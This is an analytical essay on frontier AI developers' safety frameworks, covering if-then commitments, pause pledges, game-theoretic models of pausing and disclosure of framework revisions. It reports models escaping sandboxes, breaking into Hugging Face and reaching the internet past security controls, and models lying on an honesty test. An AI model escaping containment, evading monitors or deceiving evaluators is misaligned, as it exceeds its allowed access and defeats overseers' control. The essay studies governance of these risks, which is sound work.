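In 2023, Anthropic tried to fix the details in advance. It set out lists of controls, tests for its board to approve beforehand, 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 it replaced these with more general requirements. Staff had to make the case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and safeguards had to achieve an outcome instead of matching a list. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. Since February 2026 it has asked only for a "strong argument" that a future model is safe, because it found lists of controls for future levels "overly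 rigid".

OpenAI's experience supports Anthropic's complaint about lists. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the Hugging Face breach had shown why it should not rely only on sandboxing, which is meant to contain a model in an isolated environment. A framework that had made sandboxing the permanent safeguard in 2025 would have locked in a mistake within a year. OpenAI had already described the examples in its framework as illustrative and not a definitive checklist.

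But an outsider can check a list item by item, whereas somebody has to judge whether an argument is adequate. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on its risk assessments. The policy guarantees an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

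Precise rules have weaknesses too. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%. Outsiders could use the number to spot the problem at once, but xAI could also aim just below it, even though a score of 49% is hardly evidence of honesty.

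### Reading the condition narrowly

A developer can leave an if-then commitment unchanged but decide that its condition does not apply. The clearest dispute of this kind concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use.

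Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project, says OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that these safeguards apply only when a model with High cyber ability also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, also reports this reply and the phrase it relies on, "in conjunction with".

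That phrase does appear in the framework, in the column that describes the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with cyber skills, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, could get around the company's own monitoring. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. The critics therefore have the better case on the wording, and Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the text unambiguous. OpenAI's reading still makes some sense of the rule's purpose, since a safeguard against models that act alone for long periods is less useful when a model cannot do so.

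OpenAI's position is weak because, according to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. It treated the lack of a demonstration as a reason to skip the safeguard. If the framework had required OpenAI to show that the model lacked the ability, the same uncertainty would have meant applying the safeguard.

The dispute returned in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Some safety experts told Nolan the models appeared to have reached Critical. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either develop working exploits "of all severity levels" for unknown flaws in many hardened systems or, when given a general goal, devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets. Tyler Johnson, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the models, but acknowledged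 that nobody could be sure the exploits met the "all severity levels" test. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. In August it wrote that it had rated its earlier models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved. It gave no separate rating for the other model, which was unreleased.

Gallagher describes a similar case at Google. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that the updated mode had already been running on a new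 model. That is an inference, and the Midas Project campaigns on these issues. Outsiders could not check, because only Google knew which model it was running. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google must reassess an updated model only if it also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

### Leaving the consequence vague

The promised safeguards can also be worded so loosely that almost anything satisfies them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch judged version 2 clearly better than the 2023 text but complained that OpenAI seldom states how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It called the High standard "super vague" and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

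OpenAI's rule for Critical models also has a gap. The company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it writes that standard itself, so the halt could end as soon as it has put both in writing. The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but this again depends on what "sufficiently" means.

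Legislation may not fill the gap. According to Gallagher, the separate document Anthropic published to satisfy California's Senate Bill 53 defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The legally enforceable text would then lack the "then" half of an if-then commitment. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal purposes, but OpenAI (2026) describes the voluntary framework as the foundation and the legal document as applying relevant parts of it.

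### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under an if-then commitment, the developer itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that requires safeguards. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's reasons for the 2026 rewrite of its policy. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare one crossed. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" that the earlier policy put on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, though he is not a neutral judge.

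A stricter consequence can backfire by giving a developer more reason not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose that declaring costs the developer K in safeguards and delay. If it says nothing, outsiders find out with probability d, and it then loses R in reputation, fines or customers. A developer that counted only its own costs, and not the harm to the public, would declare when K is less than d × R. If, for illustration, K is 100 and R is 300, it would declare only if the chance of discovery were above one in three. If K fell to 20, a chance above one in fifteen would be enough.

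Anthropic's rewrite lowered K. Giving outside testers access to the models would instead raise d, and the developer could then keep the stronger safeguards. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such outside review, and it treats its own arrangements as an experiment. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

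The few recent events fit the algebra. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been crossed, under a version of its framework in which the declaration doesn't automatically trigger a pause. OpenAI's declaration about its Astra model was much more burdensome for the company. But it came a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when outsiders were already arguing in public that OpenAI's models had reached Critical.

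The Astra case also shows the link working, because OpenAI read the condition broadly and acted on preliminary evidence, even though this disrupted its own work. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out Critical ability. It still paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions on its own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm.

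OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections two days after confirming the model's Critical rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In November, it gave vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, which it had also rated Critical and had built to find and exploit security flaws, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Neither release contradicts the framework, because an if-then commitment lets a developer release a very dangerous model once it has the safeguards. The public's protection therefore depends on how good those safeguards are.

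### Protecting only the form

The thresholds, tests and lists of controls in these frameworks are too unstable to make unamendable. What remains is the outline of the promise, which could read as follows:

> If a model has reached a capability threshold in the framework, or the developer cannot show that it has not, the developer will not train the model further, use it internally or release it unless the developer has safeguards in place and has described them well enough for an outsider to review.

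No developer uses this wording. The clause about what the developer cannot show is there because of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it matches what OpenAI did with Astra. The sentence leaves open which abilities count, how to test for them and which safeguards to use. Safeguards for training can differ from those for release. The developer need not publish every detail, since some would help attackers. Anthropic's arrangement, in which outside reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, would be enough.

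The if-then rule holds up well against new evidence, with one serious doubt, which is that thresholds may turn out to be the wrong trigger. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated only High when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, during an internal test and before any rule for Critical models applied. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement-learning runs and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also introducing safeguards earlier in development. If developers come to protect every model at every stage, a threshold rule would be redundant but harmless, because it sets a minimum and lets developers do more.

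The pressure to drop the rule is greatest when it binds, as Karnofsky's remark shows. Outsiders can see only part of a breach, because they can tell whether a description of the safeguards exists but not whether a model inside the company has crossed a threshold. The public could argue about GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both its framework and the model's safety report.

A mistake in the sentence would do fairly little harm, most likely by delaying a useful model. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated high severity, and holding back such a tool would make defenders' work harder. But the developer chooses the safeguards and can still correct a threshold that is too low, so the delay should seldom be long.

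The protected sentence's biggest weakness is that a developer could remove its effect without amending it. The developer could raise or delete a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for research and dropped persuasion from its framework, and the sentence would have allowed both changes. A developer could also describe weak safeguards and carry on. The sentence would at least require it to show those safeguards to a reviewer, but changes to the thresholds need separate rules on disclosure and approval.

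The ease of compliance is also the best argument against such a commitment. A company could advertise a permanent commitment that requires almost nothing of it, and the public might find it more reassuring than it should. GovAI similarly doubts that an Anthropic Risk Report admitting to an unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction as a broken pause pledge. But a more demanding clause would increase the pressure on a developer to deny that a model had crossed the threshold, and the developer might abandon the clause when it became expensive. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's earlier policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. A clause that mainly requires a developer to have safeguards and explain them puts it at much less of a disadvantage to its competitors.

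GovAI also warns the industry against settling too early on one approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have only about eight and a half years of combined experience with frameworks, and all three still tie thresholds to some response. The one clear change to the outline came when Anthropic stopped making most of its own work conditional on the safeguards. If that was an honest correction, as Anthropic maintains, the estimated rate of corrections is about 0.12 a year. In the earlier calculation, which assigns 4 units of harm to each blocked correction, making a rule unamendable is the best choice when the rate is below about 0.19 a year. But the estimate rests on a single event at companies that borrowed from one another's frameworks, so it only weakly supports protecting the outline. Developers revise the details far more often, which makes them unsuitable for unamendable rules.

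## Pledges to pause development or release

The if-then sentence drafted above would stop a developer that had no safeguards to describe, but not one with poor safeguards. A pause pledge goes further by committing the developer to stop or delay training or release until its safeguards meet a standard, however long that takes. Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in 2023, later widened its exceptions, and dropped it in February 2026.

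### How Anthropic's pledge changed

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The only exception was an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes Anthropic's example, in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped, and AI would help stop it. A competitor that was only ahead or somewhat careless would not have met that description.

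Version 2, from October 2024, had the much wider exception described earlier, which applied if any rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that if it used this exception, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Several companies were building similar models, so one of them was likely to trigger the exception eventually, and GovAI concludes that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. But the clause was in a footnote, and many people continued to read the pledge as binding. GovAI says Anthropic failed to correct them.

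Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, published on 24 February 2026, has no general pledge to pause. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to deliver the safeguards it still promises unconditionally. The company added a promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard that works better than its own, if the cost is similar.

Anthropic sets out its promises to delay in Appendix A of the policy. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a fictional scenario in which Anthropic discovers that its newest models are unsafe while it has a two-month lead. Under Appendix A, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up the lead. The delay costs it perhaps $2 billion a day in market value. Appendix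 A would not have required a delay if Anthropic had been level with its rivals and they had not adopted the stronger safeguards.

Under version 2, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs, or if it can do so without giving up too much.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause and the Seoul commitment

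OpenAI's exception for competition, described earlier, applies only after a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Before using it, OpenAI must also confirm that the risk landscape has changed.

Outsiders can check the use of this clause more easily than they could check the use of Anthropic's version 2 footnote, because a rival's release is public, while a rival may pass a capability threshold privately and Anthropic would have had to guess. OpenAI would also have to announce that it was using the exception. However, it still decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" and whether an adjustment would "meaningfully" increase the risk.

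The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit make no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. Each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider severe risks intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed. If a signatory considered a model intolerably risky but went ahead because others were doing the same, it would violate the text of this commitment. But the commitment is voluntary, and a company could avoid violating it by setting its threshold higher.

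### The argument over the removal

Anthropic defended its decision in the post that announced version 3.0. It said the old policy had worked in some ways, since the need to comply had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and the ASL-3 protections had proved feasible. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty about the risk left it with a weak case for asking governments and rivals to act.

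Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet its higher standards alone. The research institute RAND has defined a security level that should protect model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and thinks a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Anthropic could have defined its higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

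The policy also claims that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A reader's comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a numerical version of this argument. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if one of the others does. Under those assumptions, a careful company that stops alone makes the world less safe.

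GovAI objects that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted others to act. The strength of this objection depends on the probability, s, that a lone pause would bring about an industry-wide slowdown. Suppose that such a slowdown would raise the probability of a good outcome to 95%. The pause is then the better choice if 0.95s + 0.6(1 − s) is greater than 0.8, which requires s to be above about 0.57. That is a high probability for one company's announcement, though s was presumably higher after the Hugging Face breach than it would have been otherwise.

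Readers who commented on Karnofsky's defence of the change were angrier about honesty than about strategy. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, and had invited people to hold Anthropic to it. The commenter argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. Another said that people had chosen careers based on the pledge.

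Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, because nobody had managed this kind of risk before. He pointed out that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses, as his 2024 primer does, and that he had expected the policies to reduce risk mainly by leading to regulation. But the critics mostly objected to what other Anthropic staff had told them, and Karnofsky's own writing is not evidence of what those staff said. He said he had seen few specific examples of such promises.

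Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the strategy behind the policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which pushes its competitors to race as well. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

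The two researchers who wrote GovAI's analysis disliked the removal at first and came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic:

1. It could keep the pledge and really pause, which would mean falling behind.
2. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.
3. It could drop the pledge, say why, and offer something else, such as the Risk Reports.

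They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They still worried that companies which had copied Anthropic's framework would drop their own commitments and offer nothing in return. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction, proposing federal legislation in November.

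Another option was to keep the pledge and fix the exception, so that one company's pause would give the others a reason to pause too.

### A game with two developers

Suppose a developer and its only rival must each decide whether to pause. The payoffs below are invented and include only each company's gains, not the risk to everyone else. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
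|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, the developer gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

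An unconditional pledge to pause leaves the developer worse off. Once the rival knows that the developer will pause whatever happens, it continues, because it gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. The developer then gets 0, when it would have had 2 without the pledge. This is the simplest form of Anthropic's collective-action argument.

Now suppose the developer promises to pause if the rival does, and to continue otherwise. If the rival believes this, it can no longer expect to get 4. It gets 3 if it pauses and 2 if it continues, so it pauses, and so does the developer.

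The developer has a reason to break its promise, because once the rival has paused, the developer could get 4 by carrying on. A rival that expects this will expect to get 0 from pausing, and won't pause. The promise therefore has to be hard to withdraw, but it does not have to be unamendable. If the developer must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing, the rival can restart work when the notice appears, and the developer ends up near 2, which is less than the 3 it had. A notice period is long enough if the rival can resume training before the period ends.

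The rival also has to be confident enough that the developer will notice its pause. Let q be the probability that the developer misses it. In that case the developer continues and the rival gets 0. The rival's expected payoff is 3(1 − q) if it pauses and 2 if it continues, so it pauses only if q is below one third.

A rival could also fake a pause and secretly continue. If f is the probability that this fools the developer into pausing, the rival's payoff from continuing rises to 2 + 2f, and it pauses honestly only if 3(1 − q) is greater. If f is 0.2, q must be below 0.2. If f is 0.5 or more, no amount of visibility is enough to make the rival pause honestly.

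These calculations also bear on Anthropic's change of starting point. Under a rule like its version 2 footnote, the developer keeps its strong safeguards, or its pause, unless it catches the rival going ahead without equivalent ones. A rival that pauses is therefore safe even if nobody notices its pause. A rival that secretly continues gains only if it isn't caught. If the developer catches it with probability d, the rival's payoff from continuing is 4 − 2d, so it pauses if d is above one half. Under a rule that starts from continuing, the rival pauses only if the developer would see its pause with a probability above two thirds.

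Continuing is probably easier to detect than pausing, because a company that continues will eventually release something. By this reasoning, the old footnote was better designed to draw a rival into a pause, although it left Anthropic more exposed to a rival that cheated. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wrote the footnote with this in mind.

Real developers have more than one competitor. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause frontier development together (Quartz, 2026). Tech Trenches, the newsletter that published *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed this at the time as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. If a developer pauses only when four rivals all do so, and each would join with an independent probability of 80%, the chance that all four join is about 41%.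 Reciprocal pledges also don't settle who pauses first, so two companies that have each promised to follow the other can both keep their word by continuing development.

A company with a lead faces different payoffs because it can pause alone for a while without falling behind. Appendix A reflects this by tying Anthropic's delays to its lead. But the obligation then disappears in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

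### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 although no pledge required them to. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, which would have required a halt. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

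In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused alone, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the pause was over, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

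In the game, pausing alone is the worst choice a company can make. OpenAI probably faced different payoffs, because its models had broken into other people's systems and continuing risked more break-ins and a worse reputation. If so, incidents can lead companies to pause without a pledge, but only after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic's pause was voluntary and did not follow an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that the company had decided its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. It therefore delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; six weeks is nearly half of a three-month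 lead.

Anthropic would extend its training delay if necessary, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

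Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. One reader under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that a fake delay would be so egregious that somebody inside would report it. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than an essay, and disclosing a pause in one could make it visible to rivals.

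The other new step is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model immediately starts to build the next, and to give researchers time to study the new model first. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks even this short wait would limit the loop. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, according to Tech Trenches, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a much longer wait, which Tech Trenches reports as 60 to 90 days.

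Neither step appears to have been part of Anthropic's policy when Amodei announced them. Version 3.4 of the policy dates from July, and Amodei calls the company's actions first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until Anthropic formalizes them, it can end the delay or the waiting period without amending its policy.

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the score is hard to compare between companies,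 according to Webtekno.

This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, and it would address the problem of pausing alone. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. In the same post, OpenAI admits that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. If OpenAI cannot see what its rivals are doing, it could not respond to a rival's pause, and q is probably well above one third.

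### Which form could be protected

A developer could promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do, to pause if they do, or only to decide whether to pause and explain its decision publicly. The five earlier questions clearly distinguish these pledges.

| Question | Unconditional pause | Reciprocal pause | Duty to decide and explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the reason for it survive new evidence? | Partly; the standard may prove unreachable | Partly; the relevant rivals will change | Yes |
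| Does pressure peak when it binds? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | For releases, but seldom for training | Only with inspection | For released models |
| What does an error cost? | A lot | Less, since rivals also stop | Little |
| How could the developer empty it? | By calling its safeguards adequate | By denying that rivals have paused | By publishing vague reasons |

Developers still make unconditional promises, but in very general terms. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would learn it was wrong or why it would then stop. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Each promise depends on what the company believes, so nobody could prove a breach, and making the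 promises unamendable would add nothing.

Anthropic's 2023 pledge was more specific. There is a serious argument that it should have been unamendable, because it was meant to resist commercial pressure and Anthropic removed it before it had ever forced a pause. But a company that expects a pledge to ruin it will either decide that its safeguards are adequate or withdraw the whole framework.

The earlier calculation does not settle how best to protect a pause pledge, because the result depends on whether changes to the pledge were corrections or weakenings. Anthropic loosened its pledge in October 2024 and removed it in February 2026, two changes in about 29 months, or 0.83 a year. If both were honest corrections, and blocking each would have done 4 units of harm, an unamendable pledge would have done about 3.3 units of harm a year, and a compulsory delay would have been the best protection.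 If both were weakenings, an unamendable pledge would have been best. The disagreement over the removal is about whether it was a correction or a weakening.

A law could make an unconditional pause workable by fining every company that continues. If the fine is worth more than 2 in the game's payoffs, each company does better by pausing whatever the other does. If it is worth between 1 and 2, a company pauses only if it expects the other to. Amodei argues that legislation is the only way to get widespread compliance, and in the game his argument holds as long as companies cannot observe one another. But legislators would be making that commitment, and they could amend it.

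A reciprocal pause pledge belongs in a safety framework but should not be unamendable. It needs a list of rivals, a definition of a pause and an agreed kind of evidence, all of which will change as companies enter and leave the field. Requiring notice before any amendment gives rivals the assurance they need and still allows corrections. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could confirm a pause, and until someone can do so, a reciprocal pledge is mostly a statement of good intentions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised.

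That leaves the duty to decide and explain, which could read as follows:

> The developer will decide whether to pause or continue with each model that has reached a capability threshold or that it cannot show to be below one. It will publish the decision, its reasons, any safeguards still missing, and any conduct by rivals that it relied on in deciding.

The duty applies to every such model because a developer could easily evade a duty limited to unsafe ones by saying nothing and leaving the public to assume that it had found no problem. If the developer must make a statement about every model, anyone can see that silence is a breach once the model is on sale. For models that a company uses only internally, outsiders would need help from staff or evaluators to detect a breach.

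Anthropic already does part of this by explaining in its Risk Reports why it decided to proceed. GovAI says no other frontier company does so in a structured way. When Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. OpenAI's adjustment clause requires the company to admit the adjustment but not to explain its reasoning in full. A developer could adopt the duty without losing ground to competitors, so the main argument Anthropic made against its old pledge would not apply.

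A weakness of the duty is that it never requires a developer to stop. A developer could announce that its safeguards were inadequate, blame its rivals and carry on. The threat of lawsuits also discourages candour, since a company that admits to a missing safeguard gives plaintiffs evidence against it. Its lawyers will press it to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient. The requirement to name missing safeguards makes a false statement easier to expose later, but does not prevent one.

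Even so, the explanation could help produce a pause. A developer that says it is continuing because two named rivals have not adopted a particular safeguard tells those rivals and any regulator what would change its mind. If the rivals then adopt the safeguard, the developer has to stop or publicly give a new reason for continuing.

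## Disclosure of every revision

A developer that must explain its decision to pause or continue can still rewrite the framework in which it defines its terms. A duty to disclose every revision would still allow any change, as long as the developer made it public.

### What full disclosure contains

Readers need both the old and new text to see how the developer's promises have changed. A marked comparison, or redline, shows every inserted and deleted word, so readers don't have to search two long documents for small edits. A list of changes explains the edits in plain sentences, and a reason for each helps readers judge whether it is a correction or a weakening. If the developer publishes all this before the revision takes effect, critics can respond while the developer can still reconsider.

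Readers can check the list and the comparison against each other. The developer writes the list and may leave something out or describe it flatteringly, while software produces the comparison. But after a complete rewrite, nearly every line of the comparison is marked, so readers learn very little from it. A table showing whether the developer kept, changed, moved or dropped each old commitment would be more useful. British drafters publish such tables when Parliament consolidates several statutes into one, to show where each old section went. No AI developer appears to publish one.

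### What the three developers publish

Anthropic comes closest to full disclosure. It links all nine versions of its policy on one web page, with marked comparisons for five of the eight revisions (2.2 and 3.1 to 3.4). The page has no comparisons for 2.0 and 3.0, the two largest rewrites, or for 2.1, in which the company dropped a promise. The policy also ends with a change log, but the entry for 3.0 does not itemise the changes. It describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post that summarises the changes and the reasoning behind them. According to GovAI, the rewrite did not lower any safeguards already in place.

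Anthropic has also loosened its rule on disclosure. In version 2.1, it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". In version 3.4, it promises to publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date", so it no longer has to give any notice. The change log doesn't mention this difference. Anthropic most likely made the change in the 3.0 rewrite, which the log doesn't itemise. The practical loss is small because the earlier wording guaranteed very little notice, but the change shows that a disclosure rule is as easy to weaken as any other.

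OpenAI's clearest rule on revisions is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI promises to log the changes and justifications for "material updates" and publish them within 30 days of the update. This rule doesn't cover the Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical levels, though OpenAI did append a list of changes to version 2 of that framework. OpenAI also announced a rewrite in August 2026, before the new text was ready, according to Axios. The public has therefore known for months that a change is coming but not what it will be. Anthropic publishes the full text of its revisions but doesn't have to announce them in advance.

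In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google promises to update the document at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or has not been followed. Under the heading "Past Updates and Changes", it gives only the dates of the two earlier versions and links to them. Google DeepMind has described the main changes in blog posts, but a reader who wants a complete list has to compare the versions.

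| Part of disclosure | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Google 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | On or before the effective date | Within 30 days after a material update | No deadline |
| Old texts | All nine versions online | No promise | Links to earlier versions |
| Marked comparison | For five of eight revisions | No promise | None |
| List of changes | Promised; not itemised for 3.0 | Promised for material updates | None |
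| Reasons | Usually given, not promised | Promised for material updates | None |

None of the three companies promises every part of this disclosure. Anthropic promises to record the changes but not to justify them. OpenAI promises to justify only the changes it considers material, and possibly only after they have taken effect.

### Changes that outsiders found

The best-known dispute about an unlisted change concerns version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the safety level after ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the company had abandoned the promise and that the policy's version history did not flag the removal.

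An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching ASL-4, and these were still missing.

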